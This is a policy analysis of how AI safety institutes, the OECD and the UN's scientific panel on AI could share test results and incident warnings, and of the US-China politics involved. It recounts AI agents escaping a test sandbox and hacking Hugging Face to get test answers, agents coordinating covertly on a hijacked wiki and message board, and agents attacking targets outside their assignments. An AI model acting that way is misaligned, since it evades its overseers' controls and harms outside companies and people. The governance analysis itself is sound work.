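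The German case shows that a reporting deadline achieves little when nobody notices the incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has also sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported in time. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

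### How news of the Hugging Face breach spread

The attack on Hugging Face, the subject of the UN Panel's first brief, is a harder test of these arrangements because it did affect another company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release and deactivated after the attack.

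OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, before the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. A week later it added that they had also used accounts on four other services. It published a longer technical report on 26 August.

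#### Who was told, and under what duty

OpenAI contacted the companies directly involved, including Hugging Face and the maker of the software through which the models had escaped. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew.

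No AI law clearly required any of this. California's law excludes incidents during safety evaluations, and a state official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The EU's Article 55 duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the EU might have a stronger argument if that model was on the European market at the time.

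The exemption for evaluations is understandable, since a developer should not have to notify the state each time a model does something dangerous in a closed test, but an attack on another company goes beyond that. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law.

Countries outside these arrangements depended mostly on public statements. Thailand, for example, belongs to neither GPAI nor the institutes' network. On 31 July 2026, its cyber response team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* to pass on what OpenAI had already disclosed.

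#### What the other bodies could have done

The OECD's monitor could have found the story after Hugging Face's announcement, but it had no way of finding the alert of 27 June. It might also record the breach as several incidents, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and important facts about the breach came out over about six weeks. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event.

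The OECD's standard form would have suited the breach better, because it has fields for whether several AI systems interacted, how independently they acted and what the company did afterwards. But it also has a field for steps to reproduce the incident, and publishing those could help other attackers. An urgent report would have to go to a small group first, with a safer version for the public later.

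The UN Panel published its brief two months after OpenAI identified its models, which is fast for a scientific assessment but much too slow for a warning. The Panel's work was more useful for deciding next whether governments should change how they supervise such tests, but even for that purpose the Panel could not demand OpenAI's records.

The institutes could have acted soonest because their staff run similar tests. Yet the agents in AISI's evaluation began targeting real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The cases differ because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and none escaped. But AISI later wrote that it had not reconsidered that access quickly enough as models improved. A short technical notice advising every institute to check what its agents could reach online might have led AISI to reconsider sooner.

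The network has the skill to write and understand such notices, but it lacks the authority to make companies report to it, so it may not get the facts while they are still useful. Membership also matters more here than in testing, because an AI agent can attack a computer in any country. If a warning reached only the network's ten members, most potential victims would learn of the threat later.

Governments that cannot get early warnings can still prepare. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, OECD) presents a guide that advises policymakers to reduce weaknesses, stop harm from spreading and stay able to adapt. A small country might, for example, keep spare copies of important records and train people to respond to an attack.

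### Checking whether developers keep their commitments

Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether it had followed its own safety rules. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. According to Mission Local, METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack.

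OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but not judge whether managers should have acted on the signs they had in May. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were publicity stunts. Hugging Face's independent discovery makes that hard to believe in this case, but an official investigator with full access to the records could have given a better answer.

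Companies can also change their promises before anyone can test them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. A company that changes a promise before acting against it has not technically broken it. An outside checker would need to keep the old versions and ask for a reason for each change. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework could help record these changes, but the OECD does not check whether the reports are true.

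California has tried to make such commitments enforceable by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Its attorney general can seek penalties, but the law does not require outside audits. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

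An earlier California bill would have required yearly third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. The objection has some force because audits of a few large companies would miss dangerous models built elsewhere. But the 2026 incidents that led to this debate came from some of the largest developers.

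The EU comes closest to performing this task. Its AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for some of these proceedings. However, the office's powers are new and its staff is small. It enforces European law, so it can enforce a promise made at an international summit only if that law contains a similar duty.

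Most of the network's members lack the authority to investigate a company's conduct. They could test whether a safeguard works as the company has described it, but they usually could not make the company show them its internal messages or explain why it ignored an alert. They would also need some new skills, because such an investigation involves interviewing staff and following a decision through the company's records, which is closer to accident investigation than to a hacking test.

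Adding members would do little to help these bodies see developers' records. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and unless they want to sell in a market with strict rules, such as the EU, only their own governments can force them to open their records.

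## Whether the United States, China and other funders would support closer links

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the United States and China can largely decide what an international body learns about those models. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but does not belong to the institutes' network, while the United States belongs to the network but objects to the UN's role. Any closer link between the institutes, the OECD and the UN would have to be one that both countries could tolerate or that could work without one of them.

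### American objections to a UN role

When the UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and voted no. Its delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Only Paraguay also voted no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

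The Panel had not yet published anything, so the objection was to the UN's authority over AI rather than to any finding. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass by consensus. It also took part in the first Global Dialogue, though only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

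On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States seems willing to let governments exchange views on AI at the UN as long as those discussions do not lead to rules.

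The United States is also concerned about cost. In 2025 it joined the consensus on a UN resolution about the security of information technology, but warned in its *Explanation of vote* that the new UN mechanism on the subject must not add "any new exorbitant costs". Although the resolution was not about AI, the US position suggests that it might accept a cheap link that gave the UN no new powers.

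Many governments besides the United States have also resisted UN texts on AI. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against the draft.

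Most of these governments support the Panel. Their objections suggest that even a popular proposal to link the institutes to the UN could fail if it were part of a contested resolution. An informal arrangement would avoid that risk.

### New tasks for the British and American institutes

Britain renamed its institute first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

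The British institute has kept much of its earlier work under its new name. It still leads an international fund for safety research and tests whether AI agents stay within their assigned tasks. But governments that want to know whether a model treats ethnic groups fairly now have less reason to ask it for help.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

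Defending American companies could bring CAISI into conflict with another member of the network, the EU's AI Office, which regulates American developers. The two can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, which would save developers from repeating tests. They would find it harder to agree on a score above which a company must act, and a UN framework for frontier models might well need such a threshold.

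So far the United States has stayed in the network. CAISI missed the third joint test in 2025, but members drew heavily on its work in the guidance they finished in July 2026, five months after the United States voted against the UN Panel. CAISI has also gained access to more models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to the agreements it had inherited with Anthropic and OpenAI.

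### What the United States could share abroad

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 may weaken CAISI's position. It sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials decide through a classified process which models the framework covers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it is unclear whether the early access will support CAISI's evaluations or be separate from them.

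Foreign partners have good reason to care which US agency sees a model first. The Commerce Department put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, whose methods and results are fairly easy to share with other institutes. The NSA, an intelligence agency, shares secrets with close allies such as the UK but would probably tell Kenya's institute or the UN Panel very little. If early access moves from CAISI to the NSA, the network could learn less about American models even if CAISI remains a member.

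The Trump administration was already refusing to release information on the AI testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government has also interrupted access to finished models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Tanner and colleagues write that many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, now want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Foreign institutes that test American models have the same worry.

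The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors might learn a lot that would interest the institutes. But the companies will be paying them, so a foreign institute would probably need a company's consent, and perhaps Washington's, to see their findings.

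### China's support for the UN and its plans for another organisation

At the February vote, China's delegate asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Governments also put capacity-building first in the consultation before the Global Dialogue. China has also published a governance initiative, an action plan and two versions of a safety framework. According to Zeng and colleagues, these documents cover the risk of losing control of AI as well as industrial development.

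China is founding its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, which will probably host the headquarters.

Chinese officials promise that the organisation will help countries build their own AI, and contrast it with an exclusive club. Experts at a private meeting that month doubted that it would do much. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the experts noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and saw more display than commitment. Some thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This was an early judgement, made only days after the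 signing, and Brookings, which published the summary, is based in Washington. Still, an organisation meant to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries will need more African members.

China is not in the institutes' network, although it has people who work on testing. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which also calls itself Beijing-AISI, helped lead Zeng and colleagues' report. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at the ITU's summit in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks. The network does similar work, and if the two groups develop separate methods, their results may be hard to compare.

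Politics on both sides would make Chinese membership difficult. Zeng and colleagues list the network among the United States' national efforts, which suggests they see it as an American project. CAISI has orders to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and would be reluctant to explain its methods to the developers of those models.

#### A direct channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI outside the UN. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous one took place in May 2024. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds the two-year gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

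According to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), the US and Chinese leaders met in Washington in September, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned talks for November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

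In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend modest talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls and access to American models. They argue that each delegation should include both senior officials and technical experts, because the 2024 talks in Geneva stalled.

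The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through between meetings. If China told the United States that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, somebody on each side would have to examine the evidence and work out which model was responsible. The institutes have people who could do that.

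The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the United States and China, but the announcements don't oblige them to warn the other 191 members of the UN. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A country in that position needs a warning from whoever notices first, and may not be able to wait for the United States and China to agree on what happened.

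### The Paris Call and incident alerts

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to bring more governments and companies into this kind of exchange. On 9 November 2026, he hosted a meeting of about 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration stayed open to other governments, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of the nine belong to the network of AI safety institutes. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are not members of the network or GPAI, and have not adhered to the OECD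 AI Principles.

The Canadian list has ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list has nine and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, also supported the declaration.

The United States did not sign Macron's Paris Call, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Meta had both accepted the White House's deadline for auditors by early December, so they do not refuse every voluntary commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call even though their own government had not, so American companies may be willing to share some things with foreign governments even when the US government does not take part.

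In the passage on incidents, governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and the alerts should build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. The wording is weaker on the details, where the signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and quickly sharing information about serious cyberattacks and failures to control AI. They would also share "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which might cover an alert like the one OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face breach.

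Under the declaration, companies and governments could share information among themselves or with each other. But the signatories did not set a deadline, choose anyone to receive the alerts or say which countries must be told. They agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI could honour the declaration by warning the French government of an attack without warning Sierra Leone's.

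The signatories said the institutes' network could help make testing methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments recognised that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This was one of Mottley's main demands for Barbados, though the declaration does not specify who would pay.

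The declaration mentions the Hiroshima process and the Security Council meeting among earlier efforts, but not the UN Panel or the Global Dialogue. A country could carry out the whole declaration through the G7 and the institutes, with no further role for the UN.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, but the commitment to publish comparable findings is still useful because anyone can check in a year whether the repository exists and what it contains.

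The British government wants to bring international norms for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Both the United States and China belong to the G20, so Britain would have to win over governments that stayed out of the Paris Call.

### Who pays for the work

None of the bodies has an obvious source of money for closer links. Each government pays for its own institute, and the network has no known shared budget.

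The UN Panel, which relies on existing UN resources and donations, is in the weakest position. The United States and China pay the largest shares of the UN's regular budget, 22% and about 20% under the scale for 2025 to 2027. The Panel's staff support therefore depends partly on money from a government that voted against it. Donations are uncertain too, because donor funding is shrinking, as Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the institutes offered to run tests for the Panel, several UN agencies might compete to manage the project.

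Lack of money also affects how poorer countries vote. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November because nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, but that does not pay for a Zambian official to follow AI all year.

The OECD can draw on a regular budget. GPAI's fee would fund little by itself, because it would bring in less than EUR 1 million a year even if all 46 member countries paid it. A small office connecting existing bodies might cost less than the new organisation whose budget Wyckoff estimated, but funders would still have to guarantee its funding for several years.

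The United States pays for international work on AI when it leads the work and sees a benefit for its own economy. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three agreements under Pax Silica, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. The department wants to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. An agreement worth $50 million would be five times the 2024 budget of the American AI safety institute.

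Other governments are more likely to pay for closer links. Germany, Japan and Spain have already contributed to the UN Panel, and Japan also belongs to the network and signed the Paris Call. These countries could probably afford a small joint office, but they could not replace American and Chinese cooperation on access to models, which does not depend on money.

### Technical cooperation during political rivalry

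Supporters of a larger role for the institutes can point out that the network's members agreed on their guidance in July 2026, even though two of the most important members had changed their institutes' missions and the United States had turned against the UN Panel. Testing methods are easier to agree on than treaties, and a government can use a good method without conceding anything about who should govern AI.

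This is good evidence that cooperation can survive disagreements among friendly governments. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, because China has never been a member. Official AI talks between China and the United States lapsed for two years, even though both had sent delegations to Geneva. Their new incident channel came from a meeting of presidents, which suggests that technical cooperation between rivals needs political approval first. Membership of the network has also involved few obligations. Members do not have to share dangerous findings or pay into a common fund, so the United States gives up almost nothing by staying in.

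Critics argue that institutes with close ties to national security would make poor partners for the UN. The British institute now has "security" in its name, and the American one assesses the models of countries its government calls adversaries. Their joint finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking may be sound, but Chinese officials have reason to distrust a comparison by their main rival and one of its closest allies. If the UN Panel relied heavily on such results, China might doubt the Panel as well.

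The institutes may also have to keep their most alarming results secret. Sharing only the rest with the Panel could be worse than sharing nothing, because the Panel might then reassure poorer countries about a model that British and American officials privately feared.

These objections are strongest for secret tests on weapons and hacking, and much weaker for work that outsiders can repeat, such as measuring how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili or how often an automated grader makes mistakes. If an institute publishes its prompts and scoring rules, a Chinese or Brazilian laboratory can run the same test and object if it gets a different result. At the February vote, the British delegate similarly asked the Panel's members to publish how they use evidence and handle disagreements.

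Security ties also help an institute hire people who understand weapons and get warnings to those who can act on them, as when the British cyber agency issued advice on the day of the Zero Energy results. They have not stopped the British institute from publishing embarrassing findings about American models, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on targets outside its assignment. It is harder to know what CAISI would do if an American model failed badly while a Chinese competitor passed. Other governments could judge its independence by checking whether it runs the same tests on both countries' models and publishes the results either way.

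## Ways to connect the institutes with the OECD and the UN

An American official who objected to the UN Panel said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. A plan to put the AI safety institutes under a UN body would therefore probably fail. But the institutes, the OECD and the UN could exchange test results, warnings, methods and skills without any of them having authority over the others.

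Researchers and officials have proposed five ways to link the institutes with the OECD and the UN. Their proposals give no budgets and leave many practical steps open, so some of the steps described here are inferences.

### Sending test results to the UN Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no laboratory, and according to its preliminary report, the institutions that could independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University suggested a way to use the ones that exist. National bodies, such as AI risk institutes or ministries, would assess their own country's risks and report to the Panel, which would combine the reports into a global view.

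Fournier-Tombs takes this model from other fields. The UN's aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency both use national self-assessments, and the World Health Organization monitors the risk of epidemics in a similar way. In some of these cases, an international agreement requires governments to monitor risks, and the UN gives them a framework for reporting. No agreement requires this for AI, so a government could ignore any question it did not want to answer.

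The proposal also needs some changes before it would suit frontier models. National reports make sense for risks that depend on a country's laws or on how widely people there use AI. But a frontier model is much the same in Canada and Japan, and ten institutes reporting separately could give the Panel ten partial accounts of it. It would be better to organise the results by model, perhaps like this:

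1. The Panel publishes a short list of questions, such as how well safeguards work in different languages.
2. Each institute sends its published results to the member coordinating the network, with the prompts, settings and model version it used.
3. The coordinator compares results for the same model and asks the institutes to explain large differences.
4. A working group of the Panel weighs the evidence for the annual report or a thematic brief.

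The Panel could then tell all UN members about tests that few of them can run, and would depend less on results that companies choose to publish. Fournier-Tombs suggests that the OECD's policy observatory and a similar one at UNESCO could monitor AI risks in as many countries as possible and give the Panel their data.

This would probably not need a new resolution, because the UN General Assembly has already allowed the Panel to set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and analyse existing research. Ordering new tests would go beyond those powers, as would helping to write the testing framework that Camelli and de Mooij want. Using published results does not require developers' consent, but a government could still tell its institute not to take part. The work might occupy a few people at the coordinating institute and in the UN secretariat, which has no budget of its own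 for the Panel.

Fournier-Tombs warns that national reports vary in quality and are often late or incomplete. She also wants the Panel's risk measurements to be comparable from year to year. This is hard with frontier models because their abilities quickly exceed what existing tests can measure. The institutes could keep some old questions secret and reuse them for a few years while adding harder ones.

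The institutes may also lack the evidence the Panel most wants. The Panel thinks evaluators should test the whole system people use, including its tools and users, but the network's guidance covers automated tests of language models and leaves out agents. The Panel might therefore receive results that are highly comparable but address less important questions.

If governments objected to a direct link, the institutes could send their evidence to Bengio and colleagues for the International AI Safety Report, which the UN Panel already cites. This would not need a UN decision, but it would make the report and the Panel's own assessment even less independent of each other.

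### Reporting incidents at two speeds

At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure for frontier AI (transcript in Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). He said the common format for reporting incidents could eventually lead to an international AI incident response centre. The centre would coordinate alerts between governments and developers, and companies could report incidents in good faith without facing commercial or legal penalties.

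The centre resembles the emergency cooperation between institutes that The Future Society proposed in *Safer together*, but neither Cormann nor The Future Society explained who would contact whom.

The Hugging Face breach suggests that the urgent warning should be separate from the full report. Within hours of finding an AI agent in its systems, a company would tell a duty officer at the institutes' network what was happening, which software was at risk and how others could protect themselves. It would not have to name the model, which Hugging Face could not do when it announced its own breach. The duty officer would then alert the institutes and the national cyber response teams, including those in countries outside the network.

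The full report could follow over the next few weeks. The developer would fill in the OECD's form, an institute would check the technical account, and the OECD would publish a version without details that could help an attacker. The UN Panel could study these reports later to see which safeguards keep failing.

The fast channel would have helped Thailand, whose cyber response team had to pass on what OpenAI had already made public.

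Participation would be voluntary unless a law required it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories of the Paris Call could run a trial, since they have already committed to early warning systems. Cormann's promise of protection from penalties would be harder to keep, because the OECD cannot suspend Californian or European law. Legislators would have to change those laws carefully, because full immunity could let a company escape responsibility for an attack just by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop authorities from using the report itself against the company but still let them act on other evidence.

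Someone would also have to take calls at any hour. The network has no permanent secretariat, so the cheapest option would probably be to use an existing cyber response team. A new centre might cost millions of dollars a year, judging by Wyckoff's estimate for a new international body. GPAI already has experts working on AI incidents, according to the OECD, and they could keep the longer form up to date.

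The channel could easily fail if a company's lawyers delayed the first message until they had all the facts. It could also fail if companies reported so many minor faults that the people receiving the alerts stopped reading them. The network could reserve urgent alerts for serious incidents, such as an AI agent acting against outsiders without permission, and send everything else through the slower route.

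### Turning testing methods into international standards

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something. Most standards are voluntary, but a law can refer to one and make it binding. At the New Delhi session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained their value with an example from aviation. An Airbus A380 disturbs the air so much when it takes off that the next aircraft must keep a greater distance. Working out a safe distance takes research and tests in different weather, and airlines would have trouble if every country set a different one. An AI developer has a similar problem if each government wants a different safety test.

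In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI, and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
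| Institutes from the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The global standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Common terms and ways for systems to work together |

#### The Seoul group

The original signatories were the EU and ten countries. Germany and Italy signed but are not in today's network, which Kenya has since joined. Most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could write standards.

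Fort expected a small group of like-minded governments to work quickly. The evidence since then is mixed, because the network was slow to finish its first guidance, which has no safety thresholds. Fort also expected China and the established standards organisations to resist standards from such a small group.

#### The United States and China

Standards that both the United States and China accepted would probably spread, because their companies lead in AI. Fort thought incident response plans would be a good subject because they could also build trust. The main obstacle would be American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. China might also dislike a forum full of American allies, so Fort suggested that an American and a Chinese institute could meet without the others.

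Chinese experts and people from at least one member institute already attend some of the same technical meetings. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange that May, lists participants from Fudan University, Zhejiang University, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. They were discussing safety research, however, and their governments would find it much harder to agree on a standard.

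#### The global standards committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members, and had published 31 AI standards. Many countries outside the institutes' network take part in ISO and IEC work, including China, Brazil and India.

Each country has only one representative body in ISO, usually its national standards organisation, so an institute could only advise that body or offer an expert for a working group. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, and it charges for most standards, which makes them less useful to a ministry with little money.

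The UN's own standards body, the ITU, is another possible host, but Fort considers it less promising. Critics say its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have left.

#### A route from the network to ISO

Fort recommends using all three groups, with the institutes keeping their work consistent. Standards from the Seoul group could later go to the global committee. The network would first publish a testing method for free. Each institute would then take it to its national standards body, which would propose it to the committee. Regulators could refer to the final standard in their rules. The OECD could contribute its definitions, although Fort does not discuss this.

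Such standards would help countries compare test results and reuse one another's work. The national standards bodies would have to agree, but no developer would have to give access to an unreleased model. The work would mainly require several years of staff time. The free version should stay available so that the poorest countries don't have to pay for a method the institutes had released for free.

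A standard could be out of date by the time it appeared. The institutes can reduce this risk by choosing guidance that should last for years, such as advice on keeping records, repeating questions and separating practice questions from the final test, rather than a list of test questions. One of Fort's examples for the global committee, shared methods for working out what happens inside a model, may also have been premature, because NIST had listed such techniques among the subjects that needed more basic research first.

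Companies might also gain too much influence over a standard. Fort thinks the institutes could counter this by advising the national standards bodies on the public's behalf. The institutes would have to send staff to years of slow meetings, and one with few employees might reasonably prefer to have them test models.

### Sharing results according to how sensitive they are

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell the rest of the network. For each kind of information, an institute would ask whether the information might include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share the information with the whole network. Otherwise it would not, though it might tell a close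 ally. It would decide unclear cases one at a time.

| Thurnherr's category | What the institute does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Shares with the network | Standards for evaluations, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Decides case by case | Results for released models, early research findings, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what AI will be able to do |
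| "High Trust" | Does not share with the whole network | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Information can change category over time. A result obtained before a model's release belongs under "High Trust" until the release, and then moves to the "Gray Area". Detailed methods are hard to place because the techniques an evaluator uses to bring out a model's dangerous skills could also help a criminal.

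Thurnherr thinks sharing would serve British and American interests. Developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to countries with weak rules. Other institutes could also contribute more to the research. But a leak could make companies stop cooperating, and too much sharing could lead every institute to use the same methods. The joint test on school mathematics shows the danger of this, because the institutes found out why their scores differed only after several teams had tested the same model.

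#### Extending the categories to the OECD and the UN

Thurnherr wrote only about the institutes' network, but the same approach could cover the OECD and the UN Panel. An institute would publish everything in the lowest-risk category, and the OECD could add the tools to its online catalogue. For the "Gray Area", the institute would write a summary without dangerous details, ask the developer to check it for trade secrets, and send it to the Panel. The Carnegie group suggested a similar role for the institutes, as trusted intermediaries.

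The most sensitive results would stay with the institute's own government and perhaps a close ally. Each institute could report once a year how many results it had withheld and in which broad fields, so that the Panel would not assume it had found no problems just because it had reported none. It would have to word this carefully, since even the number of withheld results can reveal a lot when an institute has tested only two or three models.

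Home governments and their security agencies would have to consent, and so would developers whose agreements with an institute cover the results. The institutes would need secure computers and staff to review each document. No new international body would be necessary, though the reviews would slow publication.

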